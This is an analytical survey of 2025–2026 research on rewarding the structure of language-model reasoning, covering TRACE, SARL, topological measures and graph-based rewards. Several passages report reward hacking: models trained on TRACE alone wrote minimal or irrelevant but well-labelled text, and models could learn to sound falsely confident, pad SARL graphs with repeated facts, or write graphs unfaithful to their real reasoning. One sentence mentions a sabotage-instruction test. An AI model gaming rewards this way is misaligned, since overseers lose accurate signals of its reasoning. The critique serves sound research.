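Executable graphs suit problems that can be solved by a series of calculations or by a proof from stated facts. Four small models trained to write such graphs averaged 59% on iGSM, compared with 49% for models trained on written solutions. On MATH, the models trained to write graphs got only 19%, while models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in ordinary text got 61%.

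Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many MATH problems before, which helps them more when they can write freely. That may be part of the explanation, but most of Qwen3-4B's wrong graphs on MATH used the wrong operations or formulas. The hard part of a competition problem is often working out which calculation to do, and a graph made only of numbers and operations can't show that work. The researchers also acknowledge that the method may not suit open-ended or qualitative reasoning. The argument about the road bridge would be hard to write in this form, because no standard operation combines a March inspection with an April flood.

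Even when a task fits, running the graph guarantees only that the answer follows from the graph. A model could recall that the answer is 16 and write a graph that multiplies 16 by 1. The graph would produce the right answer, but it would not be the reason the model chose 16. Training discourages this by awarding points for using the reference graph's values, but on a new problem, someone would have to read the graph to notice.

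### Right answers with wrong steps

ProofWriter gives a rough idea of how often a model gets the right answer without the right argument. After training, the four models' graphs gave the right verdict on about 93% of the puzzles. In a separate scoring that required the whole proof to match the reference, the average was 61%. The gap suggests that on roughly a third of the puzzles, the verdict was right but the proof didn't match the reference. However, the models in the two comparisons were trained slightly differently, and some proofs that differ from the reference may be valid.

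*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides such problems into flaws inside a step, such as a logical error or an invented fact, and flaws in how the steps fit together, such as a missing or redundant step. A redundant step leaves an argument sound, while a logical error or a missing step can leave the conclusion without support.

They tested whether the flaws arise because models are unsure of the answer. Four models looked for mistakes in solutions, with and without being told the right answer. Knowing the answer made no significant difference for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and type of mistake. The models also wrote their own reasoning for four sets of questions, and knowing the answer consistently improved the quality scores on only one set.

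Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws lie in the structure of the reasoning. The experiment suggests that having the answer isn't enough, but it doesn't single out structure as the cause. A model may also fail because it can't carry out a step. Since 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) is 147, a solution ending in 105 must be wrong, but a model that has the answer still has to find the mistake.

Their remedy is to combine several attempts. The model writes five traces for the same question, and a program removes steps whose vocabulary is unusual compared with the rest. A language model turns each trace into a graph, the program merges the graphs and drops weakly supported links, and the model writes a new trace that follows the remaining graph. The researchers report better accuracy in logic and mathematics. However, this process can keep a mistake that most of the traces share and may drop a good step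 that appears in only one. The new trace may also be a better argument than any of the original five and still not describe how the model reached its answer in any of them.

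## Toulmin's parts of an argument as a score and a reward

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into parts according to the job that each part does. The argument about the road bridge could have all six:

- Claim: The bridge can carry a ten-tonne truck.
- Data: An engineer passed it in March.
- Warrant: If a bridge on this road passes inspection, it can carry trucks of that weight.
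- Backing: The inspection rules require engineers to test for that weight.
- Qualifier: "Presumably".
- Rebuttal: Unless a flood has damaged the bridge since March.

Most people would say that an engineer passed the bridge in March, so presumably it can carry the truck, unless a flood has damaged it since. They usually leave out the warrant and its backing until somebody asks for them. Naming the parts makes disagreement more specific. As *GroundWork* (2026) points out, a critic can accept the evidence but question the warrant, or add a rebuttal without rejecting the whole argument.

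### How TRACE scores a trace

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026), presented at the leading machine-learning conference ICML, turns Toulmin's parts into a score for reasoning traces and then into a training reward. A program splits a trace into sentences, and a small language model gives each sentence any of eight labels, or none. Six of the labels are Toulmin's parts. The other two, Monitoring and Evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people think about their own thinking. Monitoring covers remarks such as "Wait, I need to be more careful", and Evaluation covers judgements such as "which is correct".

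The score has two parts. The first, state validity, measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of allowed combinations. Claim, Data, Warrant, Backing and Evaluation are each allowed alone, and so are five pairs of them, such as Claim with Data. A sentence's score is the number of labels it shares with the closest allowed combination, divided by the number of distinct labels across both. A plain claim scores 1. No allowed combination contains Qualifier, Rebuttal or Monitoring, so a claim with a qualifier scores 0.5 and a sentence that only raises an objection scores 0. Sentences without labels also score 0. State validity, V, is the average score over all the sentences.

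The second part, transition coherence, looks at each sentence and the next, skipping sentences without labels. It pairs every label of the first sentence with every label of the second. Good transitions mostly lead from support to a claim, as in Data → Claim, or from a doubt back to something more definite, as in Monitoring → Claim. Bad transitions lead from one sign of doubt to another, as in Qualifier → Monitoring. The rest are neutral. The formula is

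C = ½ × ((good − bad) / total + 1),

and the final score is 0.7V + 0.3C.

Suppose that a model has to work out how much a shopper saves on a shirt, and that the labels come out like this:

| Sentence | Labels | State score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The shirt costs £40 and the shop takes off 15%. | Data | 1 |
| 2. So the saving is probably £6. | Claim, Qualifier | 0.5 |
| 3. Wait, let me check that. | Monitoring | 0 |
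| 4. Ten per cent is £4 and five per cent is £2, so it is £6. | Data, Claim | 1 |

V is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Of the six pairs of labels, three are good (Data → Claim, Monitoring → Data and Monitoring → Claim), one is bad (Qualifier → Monitoring) and two are neutral. C is therefore ½ × (2/6 + 1), or about 0.67, and the final score is about 0.64. If we delete "probably", V rises to 0.75, C to 0.875 and the score to 0.79, although the reasoning is the same.

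TRACE uses much less structure than an argument graph contains. It treats the trace as a chain of labelled sentences, with links only between neighbours. It counts Data → Claim as good whenever a fact comes just before a conclusion, whether or not the fact supports the conclusion.

The classifier's labels are also rough. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand, and the classifier's average F1 score against them was 0.67. Kim and Yang say this is close to the limit set by the researchers' agreement with each other, which was also 0.67. But the agreement figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so the two numbers aren't comparable. The classifier was best at recognizing qualifiers, which are hedges (0.82), and worst at recognizing warrants, which connect evidence to a conclusion (0.55).

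### A correlation of 0.74 with accuracy

Kim and Yang collected 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks. For each of the 273 combinations of model and benchmark, they calculated the average TRACE score and the share of right answers. The correlation between the two was 0.74. In a summary for general readers, Kim and Yang write that "AI systems that reasoned more logically gave more accurate answers".

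The correlation of 0.74 is probably somewhat too high because of how they chose the transitions. They tried every arrangement of good and bad transitions and, among those that fitted the two theories, kept the one with the highest correlation with accuracy. They do not report testing it on other benchmarks. But the transitions make up only 30% of the score, so this choice is unlikely to explain most of the correlation.

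Benchmark difficulty is a bigger problem, as it is in any comparison of averages over whole benchmarks. Models probably hedge less on easy benchmarks, and TRACE penalizes hedging. Kim and Yang also calculated the correlation for each model separately and got 0.78 to 0.91. This rules out differences between models as the explanation, but difficulty could still explain the result because each correlation compares easy benchmarks with hard ones.

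The published averages can also be used to compare the seven models on the same kind of test. Across the seven benchmark families, the correlation between the models' accuracy and their TRACE scores ranges from about −0.2 on ARC, a set of school science questions, to 0.9 on GPQA, with a median of about 0.3. With only seven models, each figure is very imprecise, but most are far below 0.74. On the AIME competition problems, for example, DeepSeek R1 was the most accurate model, at 92%, but had the second-lowest TRACE score.

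The length baseline is also weak. Across the 273 averages, the number of tokens had a correlation of only −0.15 with accuracy. But this figure combines models with very different trace lengths, such as GPT oss 120B, which averaged 503 tokens per trace, and DeepSeek R1, which averaged 2,773. Within a single model, harder benchmarks probably produce longer traces, so length could predict accuracy much better. Kim and Yang report correlations for individual models only for TRACE.

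### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Traces with right answers scored only slightly higher on average than traces with wrong answers, by 0.071 in the natural sciences, 0.057 in mathematics and logic, and 0.038 in business, economics and law. These averages cover different questions, so difficulty may also explain part of the gaps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT oss 120B and Qwen-Turbo both got 99% right, yet their average TRACE scores differed by 0.13, nearly twice the largest gap between right and wrong answers.

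Kim and Yang also tested TRACE on open-ended requests. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B responded to the same prompts, GPT-4.1 judged which response was better, and the researchers checked how often the winner had the higher TRACE score. They compared this with a rule that picked the longer trace. That rule was usually wrong, so the opposite rule, picking the shorter trace, would have been right more than half the time:

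| Rule | Mathematics | Coding | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher TRACE score | 64.4% | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| Longer trace | 36.8% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Shorter trace (calculated from the row above) | 63.2% | 55.8% | 52.2% |

TRACE was therefore about as good as picking the shorter trace. The percentages suggest there were 87 mathematics prompts, so its lead on them would be a single prompt. In creative writing it did no better than chance, which Kim and Yang expected, because a good story doesn't need much argument.

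The program may also have divided the two models' traces differently. DeepSeek R1's traces averaged 197 sentences of about 20 tokens each, while QwQ's averaged 40 sentences of about 130 tokens. A "sentence" that long can easily receive several labels, so part of the difference in TRACE scores could come from punctuation and layout.

Counting hedges might predict correctness just as well as TRACE does, though Kim and Yang didn't compare the two. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) searched the traces of seven models for words that express doubt. About a quarter of the traces contained none, and 96% of those had right answers, compared with roughly 80% of all traces. Traces without hedges probably come from easier questions, so this result has the same weakness as the correlation of 0.74. The researchers also divided the number of hedges by one more than the number of phrases such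 as "let me check". This ratio had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for length. It requires no theory of argument, and it treats checking as a good sign, whereas TRACE gives a sentence that only announces a check a state score of 0.

### Training a model to score well

Kim and Yang then trained a small version of DeepSeek R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. The full reward had three parts:

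- 2 points for a right answer.
- The TRACE score, from 0 to 1.
- A length reward of (2/π) × arctan(0.2 × the number of sentences). This is 0.24 for two sentences and 0.92 for forty, and it approaches 1 as the trace gets longer.

They compared this with a reward that left out TRACE. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.8 | 55.8 |
| Accuracy and length | 77.9 | 57.9 |
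| Accuracy, length and TRACE | 84.7 | 59.9 |

On GSM8K, adding TRACE raised the score by 6.8 points, or about 90 of the 1,319 test questions, which is too many to explain by the choice of questions. On ARC-Challenge, which the model had not trained on, the gain was 2 points, or about 23 questions, and could easily be chance. The paper reports only one result for each kind of training, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

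This is the best evidence for TRACE, because difficulty can't explain a difference between two models tested on the same questions. But it doesn't show that the trained model argues better. The model wrote four answers to each question, and training favoured those whose reward was above the group's average. When all four were right, they earned the same accuracy reward, so only the other rewards could affect what the model learned. If length was the only other reward, the model learned from such groups only to write more. Adding almost any sensible measure might have improved on that. Kim and Yang didn't test accuracy alone, or accuracy with a simple penalty on hedging.

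When all four answers were wrong, the full reward was highest for the one with the best mix of structure and length. The training method also divides each difference in reward by the spread of rewards within the group, so even a small advantage in TRACE could have a large effect.

### What happened without the accuracy reward

In preliminary runs, Kim and Yang also tried TRACE as the only reward, and TRACE with the length reward. The model learned to game the score in both setups. They report this briefly in an appendix, without figures, sample traces or the number of runs.

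With TRACE as the only reward, the traces shrank sharply to a single claim followed by minimal evidence, with no hedging. Both parts of TRACE are averages or ratios, so a trace gains nothing by being longer. A claim followed by one sentence of backing scores a perfect 1. If the classifier labels the second sentence as data instead, the transition is neutral and the score is still 0.85. Full traces on GSM8K averaged between 0.59 and 0.75 for the seven larger models. Each further sentence can lower the score, and a hedge almost always does. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. "The shirt costs £40 and the shop takes off 15%. So the saving is £8" also scores 1, even though the saving is £6.

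The length reward made very short traces less rewarding than long ones. Two perfect sentences earn 1 + 0.24 = 1.24, while forty earn 1.92. The model then wrote longer reasoning that was well structured but irrelevant. For the question about the shirt, it could write: "A percentage is a part of a hundred. So 50% is a half. Two halves make a whole. So 100% is everything." If the labels alternate between Backing and Claim, every sentence and every transition is perfect. The model could continue for forty sentences without mentioning the shirt, because neither reward depends on the question.

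Experts trying to fool e-rater found similar weaknesses by thinking about how it worked. Here, the model found them through training, without being told to cheat.

Kim and Yang report that adding the accuracy reward reduced both problems. A right answer is worth 2 points, so at equal length it always earns at least 1 point more than a wrong one. A small model also needs its trace to work out the answer, and it can't do that while writing about something else. This protection would be weaker for a model that can solve GSM8K problems without writing anything down, because that model could get full marks with the right answer and forty irrelevant sentences.

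### Learning to sound sure

In Toulmin's model, qualifiers show how far a claim can be trusted and rebuttals show when it fails, but TRACE treats both as weaknesses. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) also bases its scoring on Toulmin but treats both as strengths. It uses a language model to grade arguments partly on whether they address the main trade-offs, which count as rebuttals, and the constraints, which count as qualifiers.

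Kim and Yang publish two traces that show the penalty's effect. In the first, GPT oss 20B correctly diagnoses a man who has had psychotic symptoms for six weeks. It rules out one disorder because there was no sudden stress and another because the symptoms haven't lasted six months. The researchers marked both steps as valid, but each has a state score of 0 because the steps are labelled only Rebuttal and Qualifier. The whole trace scores 0.42. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly concludes that oxygen reacts faster in acidic solutions. Seven of its sentences are marked as wrong, but each has a state score of 1, and the whole trace scores 0.86. Kim and Yang acknowledge that TRACE doesn't measure factual correctness. They also say that the low score rightly flags the diagnosis as unreliable, but a careful doctor would reach the same diagnosis by ruling out alternatives.

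A model can also raise its score by praising its own work. One labelling example, "The answer is (B), which is correct," is labelled Claim and Evaluation, an allowed pair, so it scores 1. "Let me check whether it is (B)" would probably score 0. But some confident phrases would lower the score. According to KISTI's *TRACE-DeBERTa-v3-base*, the published description of the classifier, the Qualifier label covers certainty as well as doubt. Its sample output applies that label to "Therefore, I conclude that the hypothesis is correct", which would halve the sentence's state score. The safest style is therefore a flat statement with no sign of how sure the model is.

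This could make mistakes harder to notice. Even before such training, the absence of a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged in only 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. If training removed those hedges, readers would lose even this weak warning. After training with the full reward, about 15% of the GSM8K answers were still wrong, and Kim and Yang don't report how those traces were worded.

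Voicing doubt can also help a model find its mistakes. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut off failed solutions partway through, added a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then succeeded, more than when the model restarted from the same point without the remark. When reasoning models raised doubts with no visible error, about three-quarters of the doubts were about correct reasoning. TRACE would treat those as wasted sentences, but the remaining quarter can catch errors the model would otherwise miss.

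Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of a penalty in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on varied mathematics problems and penalized ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", even in right answers. The traces became shorter and the model's performance fell. The shorter traces may have caused some of the decline, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of doubt.

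Differences between the tasks may explain why that result seems to conflict with the gain from TRACE. The same researchers found that a confident, concise style worked well when the training problems were few or similar, and worked badly when they were varied and the test was harder. GSM8K problems are easy and much alike, so a model may lose little on them by expressing less doubt. To find out whether the TRACE-trained model learned to reason better or mainly to sound sure, researchers could test it on competition problems and count the hedges in its wrong answers before and after training.

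## Rewarding small-world structure in reasoning

TRACE labels each sentence by its role in an argument. In March 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues at Purdue University and Texas Instruments published *SARL*, which introduces a reward based on how the parts of a reasoning trace connect, not on the role of each sentence. *SARL* reports that this reward improved a model's mathematics about as much as training on correct answers did, even though it doesn't involve checking answers.

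The idea comes from the study of networks. In many social networks, a person's friends tend to know one another, and yet a short chain of acquaintances connects almost any two people. Mathematicians call such networks small worlds. Two numbers describe them:

- The clustering coefficient measures how often a node's neighbours have links to each other. For each node with at least two neighbours, we find the share of pairs of neighbours that have a link, then average these shares.
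- The average path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.

A small-world index compares both numbers with those expected in a random graph of the same size and density. An index well above 1 means the graph is much more clustered than chance would produce, without having much longer paths.

### Cycles in a model's internal activity

SARL builds on *Topology of Reasoning* (2025), in which Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on each line of its solutions and sorted the lines into 200 groups by the similarity of that activity. Some groups had an obvious meaning, such as multiplications, additions, or remarks like "Wait, no". Each group is a node in a graph, and an arrow runs from each group to the next one the model visits. If a model multiplies, adds and then multiplies again, the graph has a cycle.

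The researchers compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. The graphs of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version had about five cycles per question, many more than the original's. They also had more clustering, a higher small-world index and a larger diameter (the distance between the two nodes furthest apart). Among four sizes of reasoning model, the largest had the most cycles, the largest diameter and the best score on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

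Reasoning models also write much more than ordinary ones, and the main comparisons don't adjust for length. Cycles can be useless. All the 14-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME 2024 contained a cycle. The researchers attribute this partly to the model switching between languages. The 32-billion-parameter model had cycles in slightly fewer traces and got more answers right.

### Complex shapes or simple ones?

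Later studies looked for loops with persistent homology, a mathematical method for finding holes in a shape. Suppose we place each step of a trace as a point in space, with similar steps close together. We link points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increase that distance. A ring of points may join up around an empty middle, until longer links cross the middle and fill it in. A loop that survives over a wide range of distances is persistent.

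In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured such features in eight models' traces on 180 AIME problems. They also calculated the graph measures that Minegishi and colleagues used, and tested how well each set predicted a trace's similarity to human experts' solutions. On average, the topological features accounted for 24% of the variation in similarity, compared with 6% for the graph measures. But there were 28 topological features and only six graph measures, and having more features makes a close fit easier. After a correction for this, the figures are 11% and 3%. The traces that best matched the experts' solutions tended to have a coherent main line, short and varied checks, and no large detours near the end. The study didn't test whether the answers were right.

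Li, Zhang and colleagues compared three prompting methods in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (December 2025) and found that the more accurate methods produced reasoning traces with more loops. The first method asks for a single chain of steps, the second explores a tree of alternatives, and the third can also merge branches. On the school math problems in GSM8K, the methods were right 67%, 76% and 79% of the time, and their traces averaged 0.08, 0.27 and 0.70 loops.

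The more elaborate methods also produce more text, and the researchers say that the amount of text and time predicted accuracy better than loops did. Some of the loops may come from the measurement, because the researchers first adjusted each step's coordinates to reflect its place in the chain, tree or graph, using a different formula for each method. When they looked only at the final path to a successful answer, the correlation reversed, and more loops went with lower accuracy.

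In *Reasoning is topologically simple* (November 2026), Kapulkin and Kershaw argue that reasoning has a simple topology. Their graphs link two words if they appear in the same sentence. One of their examples is a short proof about odd numbers. The first sentence uses "odd" and "square", the second "square" and "remainder", and the third "odd" and "remainder", so the three words form a loop. The loop stays open until the fourth sentence, which fills it in by using all three words together. To calculate the score, they add up how long each loop stays open, then divide the total by the average for the same words in random order.

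Kapulkin and Kershaw applied this to the first 100 sentences of each trace from 48 models on 30 AIME problems. More capable models tended to have lower scores, meaning simpler shapes (rank correlation −0.44). In another test, a DeepSeek model carried out 26 office-style tasks with and without secret instructions to sabotage something. On 19 of the tasks, its traces were simpler on average without the sabotage.

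The researchers acknowledge that writing style could explain such results. In one of their own comparisons, human-written mathematics papers had simpler shapes than papers by OpenAI's AI in 126 of 135 pairs. But the AI papers come from a collection of solutions to open problems, so their complexity isn't a sign of failed reasoning. Critics have called these papers hard to follow, and the score may reflect that.

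The studies disagree partly because they mean different things by a loop:

| Study | Nodes | What makes a loop | Shape associated with better reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Groups of similar internal states | Returning to an earlier group | More cycles |
| Tan and colleagues | Steps, placed by meaning | A ring of steps with an empty middle | A coherent main line with short checks |
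| Li and colleagues | Steps, placed by meaning and position | A ring of steps with an empty middle | More loops while exploring, fewer on the final path |
| Kapulkin and Kershaw | Words | Words that appear in pairs but not yet all together | Fewer or shorter-lived loops |

Suppose a model goes back to an early idea and combines it with two later ones. Going back adds a cycle, which makes the graph more complex under the first method, but combining the ideas can fill in a loop, which makes the shape simpler under the last method. The same good habit can therefore move the two measures in opposite directions.

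Tan and colleagues provide some direct evidence of this mismatch. Their topological features accounted for 35% to 38% of the variation in clustering, path length, diameter and the small-world index, but only about 7% of the variation in how often a trace returned to the same node. So persistent loops and repeated visits are largely different, even in the same traces.

The studies also define "better" in different ways. They treat a reasoning model as better than its original version, one prompting method as better than another, or a trace as better when it more closely resembles an expert's solution. None of these comparisons separates one model's right answers from its wrong answers to the same question.

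### How SARL scores a trace

SARL draws a new graph for each trace, in three stages:

1. A program splits the model's thinking into steps at the breaks in the text.
2. A small language model turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program sorts similar steps into groups. In mathematics, the number of groups is roughly the square root of the number of steps, so 25 steps would form five groups. Each group is a node.
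3. Whenever one step comes straight after a step from another group, the program links the two groups. The links have no direction, and repeated moves between the same two groups count once.

If C is the clustering coefficient and L is the average path length, the reward is

C/2 + 1/(1 + L).

Suppose a trace has nine steps. The first three state facts, the next three calculate, and the last three check the result. The graph links these three groups in a chain. Only the middle group has two neighbours, and those neighbours aren't linked to each other, so C is 0. The three pairs of groups are 1, 1 and 2 links apart, so L is 4/3. The reward is 1/(1 + 4/3), or about 0.43.

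If a tenth step repeats one of the facts and the program keeps the same groups, the new step links the checks back to the facts and turns the chain into a triangle. C and L are then both 1, and the reward rises from 0.43 to 1, the highest possible. The added step contains nothing new, and the reward is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Any complete graph, in which every group has a link to every other, also gets a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues showcase one such graph, from a science problem in the Minerva Math benchmark. The untrained model spent 8 of its 11 steps on checking, got the answer wrong and scored 0.43. After training, the model got the answer right and scored 1, with a graph of four groups and all six possible links between them.

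A complete graph isn't a small world in the usual sense. Its clustering is high only because every possible link is present, and its small-world index is about 1, the same as a random graph's. Wang and colleagues left out the comparison with random graphs because the index becomes unstable when graphs are this small. Without that comparison, the reward favours dense graphs in general.

The preference for short paths also has less support than Wang and colleagues suggest. They cite Minegishi and colleagues to support the idea that good reasoning combines high clustering with short paths, but that study found longer average paths in the reasoning model than in the original model. Wang and colleagues also cite the failed-step fraction, which depends on how Claude interprets each step rather than on clustering or path length.

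A link in SARL means only that a step of one kind came straight after a step of another kind. If a model states a fact about bridges and then calculates the price of a shirt, SARL links those two kinds of step, just as it would if the calculation had depended on the fact.

### Training without an answer key

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. They compared SARL with a reward for right answers and with two other rewards that need no answer key. TTRL rewards agreement with the model's most common answer, and EMPO rewards low uncertainty. These are the results with the same training algorithm:

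| Reward | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of four benchmarks (%) | Average tokens on AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 31.7 | 64.5 | 7,728 |
| Right answers | 46.7 | 71.7 | 6,478 |
| TTRL | 42.9 | 71.1 | 6,635 |
| EMPO | 44.6 | 71.5 | 6,652 |
| SARL | 45.8 | 72.2 | 6,985 |

SARL raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 14 points, to 45.8%, without using correct answers in training. Training on correct answers reached 46.7%. Each model answered the 30 problems eight times, so these scores correspond to 110 and 112 correct responses out of 240. The paper reports only one training run for each reward, and a difference of two responses could easily be chance.

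The exact form of the reward made little difference. Rewarding clustering alone gave an average of 72.0% across the four benchmarks, and rewarding short paths alone gave 71.0%. Changing how the program groups steps, or the language model that represents them, lowered the average by about one point at most. Adding a reward for right answers raised the average slightly under one training algorithm and lowered it slightly under another.

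SARL worked much less well with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that doesn't write a separate thinking section. The model's average score rose from 18.7% to 20.7%, compared with 23.3% after training on right answers. Most of SARL's gain came from AMC 2023, a set of high-school competition problems. On MATH500, accuracy rose only from 39.4% to 39.8%, while training on right answers raised it to 45.1%. Wang and colleagues say that SARL suits tasks with long and complex reasoning, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

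SARL also trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended requests, such as planning and creative writing, which often have no single right answer. On WildBench, a collection of real users' requests, SARL raised the model's score by 9 to 10 points when GPT-4o was the judge and by 2 to 4 points when Claude 5 Sonnet was.

### Picking the highest score from 256 responses

Since a model can raise its SARL reward by repeating a fact, we might expect very high scores to go with bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues looked for this by collecting 256 responses to each AIME 2025 problem, from the model before and after training. They then drew pools of different sizes and picked the response with the highest reward from each. These are the accuracies in percent:

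| Responses in the pool | Before training: highest reward | Before training: best possible | After training: highest reward | After training: best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| 32 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 59.4 | 69.7 |
| 256 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

For the trained model, picking from 256 responses raised accuracy from 42% to 60%, but nearly all of this gain came from the first 32. Between 32 and 256 responses, the average reward of the chosen response rose from 0.71 to 0.82, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The test doesn't include a majority vote for comparison.

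Selection is a milder test than training, because a model that hasn't learned to repeat facts to raise its score will seldom do so by accident. Training can make such tricks common, as happened with TRACE when it was the only reward. SARL's training lasted only about 50 updates, and Wang and colleagues report that the model stayed closer to its original behaviour than with the other rewards. With longer training, the model might learn to repeat facts to raise its score.

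The graphs did become denser after training:

| Average over 7,680 responses | Before | After | After ÷ before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARL reward | 0.164 | 0.354 | 2.16 |
| Density (share of possible links present) | 0.129 | 0.278 | 2.16 |
| Transitivity (another measure of clustering) | 0.135 | 0.288 | 2.13 |
| Relative size of the largest complete part | 0.110 | 0.243 | 2.21 |
| Rate of returning to earlier groups | 0.200 | 0.438 | 2.19 |

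Only 0.14% of the trained model's graphs were complete. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model didn't collapse into linking every node to every other node, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the reasoning is faithful.

### Better reasoning, or finishing in time?

Another possible explanation for the gains is that the untrained model's responses were often cut off before they reached an answer. Wang and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens during training, and the untrained model's responses on AIME 2025 averaged 7,728 tokens. Wang and colleagues don't state the limit for the tests, but if it was also 8,192, most of these responses probably reached it. For example, the average would be about 7,728 if two-thirds of the responses hit the limit and the others took 6,800 tokens each. A response cut off before it gives an answer can't be scored as correct,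 even if its reasoning is good.

SARL may have taught the model mainly to finish in time, rather than to reason better. This could have happened if the program gave little or no reward to responses that hit the limit before the model finished thinking. The paper doesn't explain how it scored such responses, but several of its figures would make sense if the program counted those responses as having no graph.

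One is the number of steps, which Wang and colleagues report was only about 21 per problem for the untrained model on AIME 2025. In their showcase example, it wrote 11 steps in 982 tokens, or about 89 tokens per step. At that rate, 7,728 tokens would contain about 87 steps. An average of 21 would fit if the program found no steps in about three-quarters of the responses. After training, the number of steps rose even though the number of tokens fell.

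The density is also too low. Because each link joins consecutive steps, every graph is connected. A trace of 21 steps would have four or five groups, and connecting five groups takes at least four of the ten possible links, a density of 0.4. The average density before training was 0.129. A few very long traces could lower the average, but a much simpler explanation is that most responses counted as 0.

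All five averages in the table above rose by a factor of 2.1 to 2.2. That is what would happen if the graphs kept the same shape and slightly more than twice as many responses had a graph. If training had changed the graphs' shape, we would expect some measures to have changed more than others.

This would also explain why the reward worked so well for choosing answers before training. Choosing among 256 responses by reward gave a right answer to every problem for which there was one, even though the reward doesn't measure whether statements are true. If the untrained model was usually right when it finished, and only finished responses scored well, choosing any finished response would usually have been enough. After training, when more responses presumably finished with wrong answers, choosing by reward missed a right answer on 6 of the 24 problems that had one.

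Other training runs are consistent with this. Rewards for right answers, agreement, low uncertainty and graph shape all shortened the responses and brought accuracy on AIME 2025 to between 43% and 47%. The untrained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both scored 31.7%, even though the 8B model is twice as large, as we might expect if space was the main limit for both. SARL helped least with Llama, which has no thinking section to finish.

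There is also some evidence against this. SARL's responses were longer than those from EMPO and TTRL but slightly more accurate, so shorter responses weren't always better. Accuracy on Minerva Math also rose, from 53.5% to 62.0%, although the untrained model's responses there averaged only 5,152 tokens. However, many of those responses could still have reached the length limit despite the low average.

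The published figures don't settle the question. To settle it, researchers could count the finished responses before and after training, and repeat the test with a much higher limit. They could also train another model with a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 for not finishing. If that model did as well as SARL's, the graph would have added nothing. Finishing within the limit is useful, but it doesn't show that an argument is well organized.

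### Other rewards for graph structure

Other developers have combined a reward for structure with a reward for right answers. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write their reasoning as a graph. The model labels each step with a type, such as "known", "generate" or "reflect", and lists the earlier steps it came from. A program then rewards the graph for being in one piece, for having a path from the known facts to the answer, and for having few dead ends.

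Liu and colleagues treat right and wrong answers separately to stop these rewards from outweighing correctness. If two of four attempts at a problem are right, the right ones start at +0.5 and the wrong ones at −0.5. A right answer can gain points for having a better graph than the other right one but can't lose points for a poor graph, while a wrong answer can lose points for a poor graph but can't gain any for a good one.

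After learning to write graphs, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 40.0% right on AIME 2024. Further training raised this to 43.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 46.7% with structural rewards that put correctness first. Without that protection, training with the same structural rewards lowered accuracy to 32.5%.

The rewards for an unbroken graph with few dead ends also kept responses short. Without them, the average response length on AIME 2024 rose from 7,040 tokens to 22,500, and accuracy fell to 43.3%. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens in this test, so the longer responses could usually finish within the limit. But the program checks only the links that the model declares. If a model lists step 3 as the source of step 4, the graph has a path between them whether or not step 4 follows from step 3.

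Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use graphs to train a judge instead. A language model draws a graph of each trace, and DeepSeek-V3.2 compares pairs of traces using summaries of the graph and the text of its main path. The judge, a smaller model, then learns to predict which trace DeepSeek-V3.2 would choose. All the traces in these comparisons had right answers, so the judge learns to rank the reasoning behind right answers.

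During training, a wrong answer earns 0 however well structured its reasoning is, and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on the judge's score. This reward raised average accuracy by 2 to 4 points compared with rewarding correctness alone, across three models and two groups of benchmarks.

The judge uses the text as well as the graphs, so these gains don't show that shape matters. When DeepSeek compared the plain traces without graphs, it agreed with the graph-based preference in 79% of pairs, disagreed in 6% and called the rest ties. Zhang and colleagues argue that the graphs help in close cases, where two traces differ mainly in how they organize their steps.

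In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained models to answer medical questions. One of the rewards they tested scored "thinking quality" and length, but they gave it up after finding that it was often unstable and that the model learned to game it by writing reasoning that didn't help.

They replaced it with a reward based on a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts that links diseases, symptoms and drugs. Each question comes with a path through this graph that leads to the answer. The reward measures how many of the words for the items on that path appear in the model's reasoning. Unlike SARL, it compares the reasoning with known facts, so a well-organized trace about the wrong disease would get a low reward.

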